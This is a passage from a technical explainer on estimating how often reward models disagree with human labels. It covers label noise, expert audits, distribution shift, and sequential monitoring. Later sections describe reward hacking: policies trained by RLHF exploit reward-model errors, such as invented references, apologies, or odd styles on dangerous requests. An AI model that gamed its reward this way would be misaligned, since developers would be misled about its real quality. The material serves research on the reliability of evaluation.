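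Some of that 0.56 could come from wrong reference labels. The pairs are from RewardBench 2, which Kohli avoided because some of its reference labels come from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. When a reference label is wrong and three judges are right, the comparison counts three simultaneous errors. For judges with a measured error rate of 8%, wrong reference labels on 3% of pairs would be enough to produce a correlation of about 0.36, even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but this may not hold for the frontier models, which make far fewer errors of their own.

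Enlarging a panel of model judges adds little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the votes of 32 models with the full spread of 100 human labels per item on three language-inference tasks. The models' votes came as close to that spread as 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels would. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 labels. On a set of online comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth 1.5 human labels. When they counted only whether each model matched the most common human label, the 32 models' votes on the language-inference tasks were worth about two independent votes.

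Asking the same judge repeatedly is worse still. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgements from seven open models, which each judged ten times per item whether a response matched a reference answer. On the main part of the benchmark, ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Under a statistical model that treats repeated judgements as independent, a judge that makes the same mistake ten times looks reliable. This model underestimated the judges' total error (the rate of accepting wrong responses plus the rate of rejecting right ones) in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong responses never contained the value computed from human labels.

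Their alternative adds one parameter for the correlation between judgements of the same item, and it generally needs at least five judgements per item. On the main part of the benchmark, its intervals contained the human-based value in about 90% of settings, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, it still underestimated the total error by about 10 points. Human labels helped far more. For judges that were better than chance, revealing the human labels for a tenth of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 12.2 to 2.7 points, though the way the researchers chose those items makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

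Small samples are another obstacle. In *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), with only 50 items, the Dawid–Skene method followed human ratings slightly less closely than a plain average of five judges on all three benchmarks. Ahn's own method has fewer parameters per judge and did at least as well as the average, but it also estimates reliability from agreement between judges, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make.

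Ranking several reward models is easier than measuring their error rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, a single imperfect judge can rank candidates correctly if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every candidate. This guarantee does not hold with three or more grades. Rater labels can rank reward models in the same way, but probably not if only one of the models learned from those raters.

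### Using reward models to audit human labels

Some researchers reverse the test and use models to find mistakes in the labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with the choices of eight reward models that scored highly on RewardBench. Of the labels, 7.1% matched no model's choice, and another 18.7% matched the choices of only one to three models. They concluded that more than a quarter of the dataset raises quality concerns.

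The disagreement formula works the same way for either side, so it also applies here. If the committee's majority is wrong on 20% of pairs, a 26% disagreement rate means that between 6% and 46% of the dataset's labels could be wrong. Agreement among the eight models is weak evidence that they are right if they share mistakes, as the machine judges did.

Yeh and colleagues had three human annotators review 40 pairs from each of four groups, sorted by how many reward models agreed with the label. The more models had agreed, the more often the annotators preferred the output that the original rater chose, so the committee's votes contain information about label quality. In the group where no model agreed with the label, the researchers examined the pairs on which most annotators also opposed it, and attributed 64% of those to clear mislabelling. This group makes up 7.1% of the dataset, so even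 if annotators had opposed every label in it, its clear mistakes would make up about 4.5% of the dataset (0.64 × 7.1%). The sample is too small to say much about the rest of the dataset.

The audit also led to a cleaned version of the dataset. A language model trained on it won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original, but GPT-4 was the judge. If GPT-4 and the reward models share a preference, that preference would produce the same result even if the removed labels were correct.

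The "estimated noise ratio" in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a label-cleaning tool. The ratio is 39.0% for Anthropic's dataset and 47.8% for SHP, another set of human preferences, but only 3.6% for HelpSteer. Cleanlab flags a label when a model's prediction contradicts it strongly enough. If the model can't predict the labels, perhaps because the outputs are close in quality or the model is weak, the flagged share will be high even when every label is a careful judgement.

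Part of the 39% for Anthropic's dataset has a simpler explanation. Pan and colleagues report 321,600 samples, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 pairs, and their method scores responses one at a time. So the tool seems to have judged each response without comparing it to the other one in its pair. A good response paired with a better one is labeled "rejected", which looks like a mistake when the response is judged alone.

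Tools that flag suspect pairs help decide which pairs people should check first. To turn the share of flagged pairs into an error rate, a developer needs people to relabel random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs without seeing the original label or the model's choice. The unflagged sample is essential because only it can reveal mistakes that the raters and the tool share.

### Sending only the disagreements to an expert

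One way to save expert time is to have the expert review only the pairs on which the reward model and the rater disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the expert is always right.

| | Pairs | Pairs the expert sees | Reward model errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward model is wrong | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Only the rater is wrong | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Both are wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are right | 640 | 0 | 0 |
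| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 190 |

The reward model is wrong on 250 pairs, or 25%, but the review puts its error rate at 19%. The review also puts the raters' error rate at 11% when it is actually 17%. The review can correct cases where the reward model was wrongly counted as mistaken, but it can't find mistakes that the rater shares, so it underestimates the error rate whenever shared mistakes exist.

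Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because it biases estimates. Some studies still use it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, further testing of 62 discrepant results raised the new test's agreement with positive reference results to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handled the problem better. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 discrepancies, but the researchers didn't reclassify any results because they had used the third test only where the first two differed.

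The remedy is to send the expert a random sample of the agreed pairs as well, and weight the two groups by size. In the example, the expert would find the reward model wrong on 63.3% of the disputed pairs and 8.6% of the agreed ones, so the estimate is

0.30 × 63.3% + 0.70 × 8.6% = 25%.

The expert should review many agreed pairs as well as disputed ones. Neyman allocation would assign about 230 of the 400 reviews to agreed pairs and 170 to disputed ones, because the agreed group is more than twice as large and its error rate is also uncertain.

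### When a pair has no single correct answer

All of these calculations assume that one output is better. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine cases where more than one rating is reasonable, which they call indeterminacy. A question may be ambiguous, or raters may disagree on principle. They find that labels vary because raters make mistakes, because they hold different opinions, and because they choose arbitrarily when they find several answers reasonable but can give only one.

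When raters who would accept either output have to pick one, the labels can hide what people think. Suppose 40% of raters find only output A acceptable, 20% find only B acceptable, and 40% would accept either. If the last group picks at random, the labels split 60–40 in favour of A. If 90% of that group picks A because it comes first or is longer, the split is 76–24, although nobody's opinion has changed. A population in which 60% insist on A and 40% insist on B would also produce a 60–40 split.

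A reward model that prefers B contradicts 60% of the labels in the first case and 76% in the second, but only 40% of raters would object to its choice. To measure how many would object, a developer has to ask raters to mark every acceptable output. Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of answer a response set, in contrast to a forced choice.

They tested the consequences by having five commercial language models judge whether online comments were toxic. The usual method, which compares each model's judgments with a single aggregated label per comment, selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for indeterminacy. The size of this gap may differ for preference pairs, where raters compare two outputs instead of applying a definition to one.

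There is evidence that indeterminacy is common in preference data. Yeh and colleagues studied pairs from groups whose annotators had low agreement, and attributed only 2% of the unreliability to mislabelling. They attributed 37% to different thresholds for what counts as good enough, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to questions that depend on personal taste. Treating all of this unreliability as rater error would make the 16.8% in the earlier formula too high and the correction meaningless for those pairs.

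When there is no correct answer, a developer can still define an error rate but has to say what it measures. It could measure how often the reward model disagrees with a randomly drawn rater. If each label comes from such a rater, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes, the disagreement rate needs no correction for differences of opinion. The developer could instead count an error only when more than a set share of raters find the chosen output unacceptable. With a threshold of one half, neither choice in the example would be an error. Setting the threshold is a policy decision, as Guerdan and colleagues say of similar cut-offs.

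A developer who cares about how raters split can compare the split with the probability that the reward model's margin implies. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the right margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A reward model with a margin of 2 agrees with the majority but predicts that 88% of raters will prefer A, which is 28 percentage points too high. I think the threshold is better for safety, where an output that many people reject is a problem even if most accept it, and the random rater is better for general helpfulness.

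### Ranges, planted pairs and expert review

A developer with no expert labels can report a range. If the raters' error rate is between 10% and 20% and the disagreement rate is 30%, the reward model's true error rate is between 10% and 50%, before allowing for sampling error. Assumptions can narrow this range, but the developer should state them. For example, if the disagreement rate is still 30%, a developer who assumes that the raters' error rate is 16.8% and that the reward model repeats between a third and two-thirds of their mistakes gets a range of 24.4% to 35.6%.

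Evidence for such assumptions has to come from outside the labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that the Dawid–Skene approach requires independence, and instead derives ranges from separately validated limits on the judges' error rates. Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their audit of machine judges, finding that one label per output is generally not enough to determine accuracy when the reliability of the human labels is unknown. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) works in the other direction, calculating the best and worst results a diagnostic model could appear to have when its reference labels are imperfect. By the same reasoning, if a reward model is wrong on 20% of pairs and the raters are wrong on 16.8%, the two could disagree on anywhere from 3.2% to 36.8% of pairs.

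Planted pairs, whose correct answers the developer knows, provide some of the missing evidence. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies them as a way to monitor raters and reward careful work. One of its models of rater behaviour adds a factor θ to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of preferring A becomes 1/(1 + exp(−θm)), where m is A's reward minus B's. An ideal rater has θ = 1, and one who labels at random has θ = 0. If an ideal rater would get 95% of certain planted pairs right and the actual rater gets 88%, θ is about 0.68.

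Planted pairs tend to be clear-cut, since otherwise the developer wouldn't know the answer, so a rater who is right on 95% of them may still be wrong on many ordinary pairs. Planted pairs are more informative when they target a suspected shared bias and the developer tests the reward model on them too. Suppose 100 planted pairs each set a long, wrong answer against a short, correct one. If raters get 30 wrong, the reward model gets 35 wrong, and 22 of these mistakes are shared, the overlap is about twice the 10 or 11 expected if the mistakes were independent. This confirms that the bias is shared, but its effect on the overall error rate also depends on how common such pairs are in practice.

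Expert review of randomly chosen pairs measures the overlap directly. It is also the most expensive remedy, but prediction-powered inference can reduce the cost by using the ordinary labels in place of the machine judge's verdicts. In the example with 1,000 pairs, 200 expert verdicts combined with the rater labels on all 1,000 are as informative as about 273 expert verdicts alone. The 95% interval is roughly 20% to 30%, whereas the rater labels alone would give a range of 13% to 47%. The 200 expert verdicts cost $3,000 at $15 each, or about $8,300 at $41.67 each.

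Experts also make mistakes, and they may share some with the reward model. The formula from the start of this section therefore applies to them too, with a smaller rater error. If the experts are wrong on 5% of pairs, a measured error rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate of 20% to 30%, even without sampling error. Having two experts judge each pair independently and then discuss the pairs they disagree on should reduce that 5%, but it won't catch mistakes they both make.

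## Does a measured error rate still hold for a new model's outputs?

A measured error rate applies to the outputs, prompts and raters used to measure it, and the rate can rise by ten percentage points or more when a new policy generates the outputs. A developer can correct for a change in the mix of easy and hard pairs without collecting new labels. But if the reward model makes mistakes on the new outputs that it did not make on the old ones, the developer needs new human labels to measure them.

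### When only the mix of pairs changes

Training can narrow the range of a policy's outputs, so two outputs for the same prompt may get similar scores. In the sampling example with three margin strata, this could raise the share of small-margin pairs from 30% to 60%.

| Margin | Disagreement rate | Share under old policy | Share under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Medium | 22% | 40% | 30% |
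| Large | 5% | 30% | 10% |

The overall rate rises from 23.8% to 0.60 × 45% + 0.30 × 22% + 0.10 × 5%, or 34.1%. The error rate within each stratum has not changed, but a larger share of the pairs now comes from strata where the reward model errs more often.

The developer can calculate the new figure from the old labels, because scoring the new policy's pairs takes very little compute and gives the new shares. The reweighted estimate is somewhat less precise than one from 400 fresh labels. If the 400 old labels were spread over the strata in proportion to the old shares, its standard error is 2.9 points, the same as fresh labels on 267 randomly chosen new pairs would give.

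A change in the mix of prompts can shift the rate in the same way. On the recent Chatbot Arena votes, Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model disagreed with people on 29.2% of mathematics pairs and 42.7% of coding pairs. If those rates hold, changing the mix from 80% mathematics and 20% coding to 20% mathematics and 80% coding would raise the overall rate from 31.9% to 40.0%.

A new group of raters changes the labels that errors are measured against. InstructGPT's reward models had an error rate nearly three points higher on labellers whose judgements were not used in training. *RMGAP* (2026) tests a more deliberate change of preferences. For each of four responses written in different styles, a language model writes a prompt that asks for that style, so the best response depends on the prompt. The Qwen3-8B model chose wrongly in 30.0% of these comparisons and the Llama 3.1 8B version in 32.0%, whereas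 on the PPE votes the Llama version's error rate was 6.7 points lower than the Qwen model's. A change in preferences may therefore change which reward model is better. The evidence is indirect, because language models constructed these preferences and the prompts also differ from PPE's.

### When the rates within strata change

Reweighting assumes that within each stratum, such as small-margin pairs, the new policy's pairs are as likely to produce a disagreement as the old policy's. Training the new policy to score well may break this assumption. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers with invented references. If the old policy rarely wrote such answers, they hardly affected the measured rate. The new policy may write many of them, and the reward model will prefer them by a wide margin.

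Suppose disagreement rises as a result from 5% to 30% on large-margin pairs and from 22% to 30% on medium-margin pairs. With the new shares, the overall rate is then 39.0%, but reweighting the old labels still gives an estimate of 34.1%. Collecting more labels on the old policy's outputs would not reduce this 4.9-point gap.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a measured error rate may not hold for a new model's outputs, even if the reward model was trained on unlimited data. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the outputs in its data, which come from the first policy. Once the policy changes, a different approximation would fit better.

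In one toy experiment, each output was a point on a square and the correct reward was known. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was accurate on pairs of outputs from the first policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The policy's true reward improved at first and then got worse.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the new policy would be likely to produce. For outputs A and B, the weight is

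w = (new probability of A × new probability of B)/(old probability of A × old probability of B).

In principle, a developer could use the same weights to estimate the new policy's disagreement rate from old labels, provided that the old policy generated both outputs and the prompts and raters stay the same. In practice, the weights vary too much for the estimate to be precise. An output's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. If the new policy makes every token 2% more likely, a pair of 100-token outputs gets a weight of 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, 400 old labels give an estimate only about as precise as seven labels on the new policy's outputs would.

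Ackermann and colleagues had to dampen the weights in their language experiments. Among other adjustments, they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 52 into 1.004. On a summarisation task with a small policy, 73.6% of summaries beat a reference with their method, compared with 62.9% with standard training, as judged by a larger reward model rather than by people.

The weighting may account for only part of that gain, because the method also penalises drift from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single run of each variant, changing only the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The language experiments support the training method, but the direct evidence of falling accuracy comes from the toy task.

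In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured reward model accuracy on language model outputs. They gave small models tasks with a known reward, such as using as many words as possible from a list of 30, and trained a reward model on 50,000 preference pairs. They then kept the reward model fixed while the policy learned, and tested it on pairs from the current policy. Its accuracy generally declined, most clearly on the word list and on arithmetic expressions, and at some points was about 50%, no better than guessing. A reward model that received new labels during training maintained its accuracy, and sometimes improved, with far fewer labels in total. The advantage was smaller in a more realistic chat setting, where another reward model supplied the reference.

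The reward model's margins may not reveal a drop in accuracy. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that accuracy fell on unfamiliar prompts and fell further on unfamiliar responses. The reward model was also overconfident on responses only moderately different from the training data. A policy partway through training probably produces many such responses, so a developer who predicts the new error rate from the margins could underestimate it.

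A reward sometimes stays accurate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model with a judge that reports the probability that an answer is correct. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, which the researchers checked against an answer key, the stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 for a more conventional judge. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. This is encouraging for questions with checkable answers, but training lasted only 100 steps, and there is no answer key for human preferences.

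The error rate can also depend on which model produced the outputs. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models slightly favor outputs of the language model they were built from. When a pair contains one output from that model and one from a competitor, this bias could cause disagreements with human labels that would not occur if both outputs came from the same policy.

### Reusing a calibration set

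If a developer relies on a machine judge, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity may also go out of date. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs both, and values measured on the old policy's outputs are safe to reuse for later policies only if both stay the same. Lee and colleagues kept the judge's behaviour fixed when they simulated a shift in the true rate, so they did not test whether real judges meet this condition. They acknowledge that length and style can also influence a judge.

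Two studies derive the bias when the condition fails, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. Their formulas are equivalent. For a new policy with a true rate p, the bias is

bias = [p × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (old specificity − new specificity)]/J,

where J is Youden's J on the old policy's outputs.

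The judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 50% and a J of 0.44, and the reward model disagreed with people on 25% of the calibration set. If the true disagreement rate rises to 30% for a new policy while the judge's sensitivity falls to 40%, the bias is 0.30 × (−0.10)/0.44, or −6.8 points, and the corrected estimate is 23.2%. The developer would conclude that the reward model had become slightly more accurate, although its error rate had risen by 5 points.

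The same loss of sensitivity would cause a bias of −3.8 points when J is 0.8 and −15 points when J is 0.2, so a weak judge makes reuse much riskier. The bias disappears only if the two terms in the brackets cancel.

Fiedler shows on real data that reusing a judge's measured error rate for a new model can go badly wrong. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed whether the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, led to the right answers on MMLU-Pro questions. The calibration labels came only from Qwen's answers, to simulate a case where Qwen is an established model and Gemma 3 is a new one with no labelling budget.

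In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. With the shared calibration, its estimated accuracy was 33.0 points behind using Mistral Large's verdicts (95% interval, 19.4 to 49.3 points behind) and 21.8 points behind using Gemma 4's (interval, 11.7 to 34.1 points behind). Both estimates have the wrong sign, and both intervals exclude zero.

The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. With these rates, the formula gives a bias of about −46 points in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy, and the actual error was −52 points.

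Separate calibration labels for each model helped, but not enough. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 14 points. Using PPI++ with the shared calibration set would not have helped either. Fiedler proves that PPI++ is unbiased with labels borrowed from another model only if its tuning factor λ is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

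A developer can compare J between the two models before sharing a calibration set. In biology, the difference was clear. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both of those intervals excluded zero. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points ahead, and PPI++ with separate labels came within about a point of the truth. A large difference in J is therefore a reason not to share calibration, but a small difference is not enough to justify sharing. The check also needs labels on both models' outputs, which removes much of the labeling saved by reuse.

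### Long trajectories and random audits

Ameur and colleagues study AI agents, which complete a task through a sequence of actions called a trajectory. A judge's error rates may depend on the trajectory, for example on its length or the number of tools used. The judge's average error rates then differ between agents whose trajectories differ in these ways, even if its input doesn't identify the agent.

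Ameur and colleagues' motivating example uses labels from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), for which experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories of web-browsing agents. On the shortest third of trajectories, three judges recognised 84%, 88% and 88% of the successes. On the longest third, they recognised 18%, 36% and 48%. These figures come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun, and they don't show that length causes the drop. Long tasks may also be harder or fail in different ways, and the experts may make more mistakes on them. On the one set of trajectories that two experts labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time, but Lù and colleagues do not break this figure down by length.

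For a controlled test, Ameur and colleagues built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents and a judge whose errors vary with the trajectory. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration data, which removed sampling error in those rates. Reusing the rates still biased the success rate estimates by up to 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and the method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

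A random human audit of each agent reduced the maximum bias to less than 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time. Like prediction-powered inference, the audit corrects an average of predictions with a random sample of human labels, so it stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Here the predictions use the trajectory's features as well as the judge's verdict, and the correction accounts for unequal selection probabilities.

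An alternative is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each type of trajectory, but this required many labels in a simulation with 48 types. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's trajectories belonged to types with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's trajectories instead kept the error at about 2 points.

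Neither study tests reward models, and the size of these biases depends on the judges and tasks, but the findings are still relevant to reward models. A developer who uses a judge to estimate how often a reward model disagrees with people needs to check the judge's error rates on each new policy's outputs. A reward model, like a judge, also responds to features of the outputs, so its average error rate changes when those features become more or less common.

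A rate measured directly with human labels is not divided by J, so the error from reusing an old rate is not magnified. Using the old 23.8% for a policy whose true rate is 34.1% gives an error of 10.3 points. But reward models carry a risk that the judges in these studies did not. RLHF trains the policy to score well with the reward model, which can steer the policy towards the reward model's mistakes, whereas nobody had trained the models and agents in these studies to score well with the judge.

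### Checking the rate during training

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a policy's exploitation of its reward model is hard to detect without labelled data from the kinds of output the policy is exploring. It suggests watching how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, or how often several reward models disagree. Both checks are cheap and can help a developer decide when to buy labels, but they don't measure the error rate, because a policy can drift harmlessly and several reward models can make the same mistake.

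An ordinary 95% confidence interval is meant for one planned check. A developer who recalculates it after every label, and stops when the result looks decisive, has many chances to stop on a misleading result. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes each and checked the interval after every episode. The ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in 53.5% of the audits. An anytime-valid confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%.

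The method keeps a running score for each candidate rate, starting at 1. To test a rate of 25%, it might multiply the score by 1.375 after each disagreement and by 0.875 after each agreement. If the true rate is 25%, the average factor is

0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. If the true rate is 40%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 60 pairs, and the method rules out 25%. The confidence sequence contains every rate whose score is still below 20. The full version averages several such scores, so that it can detect rates that are too high as well as too low, and it adjusts for pairs that nobody labels.

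At the end of the simulated audits, the confidence sequence was wider on average than the ordinary interval. A developer who plans exactly ten checks can more simply use a 99.5% interval at each. These intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, and the chance that any of the ten misses the true value is at most about 5%.

The confidence sequence assumes one frozen policy and independently drawn tasks, so it does not cover a policy that changes with every training step. The developer has to freeze a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, and start a new sequence for it.

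When data keep changing, an alarm is more suitable than an estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose one that goes off when a model's performance gets substantially worse, but not when the data change harmlessly. Checking continuously does not raise its false alarm rate. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also limits the probability of a false alarm, and is meant to detect real deterioration sooner.

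The developer should check the reward model's error rate in each stratum as well as overall. An alarm set five percentage points above 23.8% would go off in the first example, where the policy merely produced closer pairs. Retraining the reward model might help less there than in the second example, where the reward model had begun to make confident mistakes.

### What a fresh audit of each policy requires

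The audit should begin with a frozen policy and a random sample of the prompts that policy will receive. If the developer wants to know how reliable the training signal is, the policy should generate both outputs of each pair with the same settings as in training. As in any weighted design, every pair needs a known, positive probability of selection for labelling, so staff can't just pick the pairs that look interesting.

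The raters should come from the same pool and follow the same instructions at each audit, because otherwise a change in the raters could look like a change in the reward model. Raters should not see the scores or know which checkpoint they are judging. If the developer uses predictions to reduce the number of labels needed, the prediction for a pair must not depend on that pair's own label.

At a disagreement rate of about 34%, a 5-point margin of error requires about 345 independent labels. These labels cost about $450 at the crowd price of $1.30 each, or $14,400 at the top specialist price of $41.67. Auditing ten checkpoints costs ten times as much.

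Old labels can guide the allocation of new ones, but they may leave too few for large-margin pairs. Using the old disagreement rates and the new shares, Neyman allocation would assign only 17 of the 345 labels to these pairs. A newly learned trick would produce the most confident mistakes there, so a minimum of perhaps 50 labels is a sensible precaution.

A developer who can't audit every checkpoint should at least audit the one chosen for release. If the developer used the reward model's scores to choose it, the selection may have favoured a checkpoint that the reward model scores too highly, and audits of earlier checkpoints would not show this.

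## Does a lower error rate lead to a better trained model?

A reward model with a lower error rate is more likely to train a better policy, but it is not guaranteed to. The error rate predicts results fairly well when the reward model is used only to pick the best of several outputs. In reinforcement learning, it is mainly useful for ruling out the worst reward models. Among moderately accurate reward models, the one with the fewest errors often does not train the best policy.

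### How training exploits errors

An error rate is the share of mistakes on a fixed set of pairs, whereas training searches for outputs with high scores. This search finds both good outputs and outputs that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a policy can give ten answers to a prompt, with true qualities from 1 to 10. One reward model ranks the best nine correctly but gives its highest score to the worst. It gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, all of them pairs that include the worst answer, so its error rate is 20%. A second reward model gives its highest score to the best answer but scores the other nine at random. It gets about half of the 36 pairs among those nine wrong, so its error rate is about 40%. The table shows the average true quality of the answer that each model scores highest in a random selection of the ten.

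| Answers to choose from | Model with 20% errors | Model with 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| 5 | 5.17 | 7.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The reward model with fewer errors does better when choosing between two answers, but worse when choosing among three or more. When choosing among all ten, it always picks the worst answer.

When more optimisation first helps and then hurts, researchers call it overoptimisation. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they measure it by comparing the policy's score from the reward model it was trained on with its score from a separate reference model. The gap shows how much the policy exploits quirks of its reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give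 high scores to responses containing apologies.

In reinforcement learning, the size of a mistake matters too, because a reward margin of m can multiply the odds of one output against another by exp(m/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reward model scores one bad kind of output 5 points above everything else. If the starting policy produces such outputs 0.1% of the time, training multiplies their odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the trained policy produces them 96% of the time. Only about 0.2% of the starting policy's pairs contain such an output, so the mistake adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. A mistaken margin of 0.05 also counts as a full error, but it changes the odds by only 11%.

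Mistakes about the best outputs are especially damaging. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward functions that are wrong in different parts of the quality range. If a reward function misranks the best outputs, a policy trained on it may look acceptable near its starting point, but its win rate collapses as it moves further away. Ranking roughly the top 40% of outputs correctly is enough for nearly optimal results.

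### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri and colleagues examine when a low error guarantees a good policy. They measure the outcome by its regret:

regret = (best possible reward − policy's reward)/(best possible reward − worst possible reward).

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The reward model's error is its average absolute difference from the true reward on the training distribution, as a share of the reward's range. A training distribution is safe if every reward model with an error below a chosen tolerance leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

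If the distribution covers every possible output, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the error that Fluri and colleagues can prove safe is proportional to the probability of the rarest output. If that probability is one in a million and regret must stay below 10%, their guarantee requires an average error of at most about 0.000007% of the reward's range. They prove that this bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

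A training distribution is unsafe at a given error tolerance if some bad policy uses only outputs whose total probability in the data is below that tolerance. A reward model can then give those outputs a huge reward while being right about everything else. For example, a chatbot might answer dangerous requests with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that overrating them hardly changes the average error. If there are a hundred such styles that don't overlap, no training distribution is safe at a tolerance of 1%.

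Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with this penalty when the training pairs come from the starting policy. The result holds if, for every prompt, there is at least one bad output that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe because of a single bad reward model, however unlikely training is to produce it, and the study does not establish how often training produces such a model in practice. The study also assumes that the policy is trained until it is optimal for the learned reward, but developers usually stop much earlier.

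Stopping training early can limit the harm from mistakes on rare outputs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that mistakes on outputs with a low enough starting probability have almost no effect during a training run of fixed length. The threshold for "low enough" shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. A rare mistake that is harmless in a short run may therefore be disastrous in a long one, even though the error rate on the starting policy's outputs is the same.

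### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can also be perfectly accurate and still train a policy very slowly. Suppose a policy produces two outputs equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the outputs correctly, but policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for RLHF, push an output's probability up or down in proportion to the gap between its score and the policy's average score. That gap is 0.5 for the first reward model and 0.01 for the second, so the push from the second is one-fiftieth as strong.

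Razin and colleagues summarise this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's outputs for one prompt. It is 0.25 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore increases this minimum time tenfold. Multiplying all scores by a constant also changes the variance, so comparisons between reward models require a common scale.

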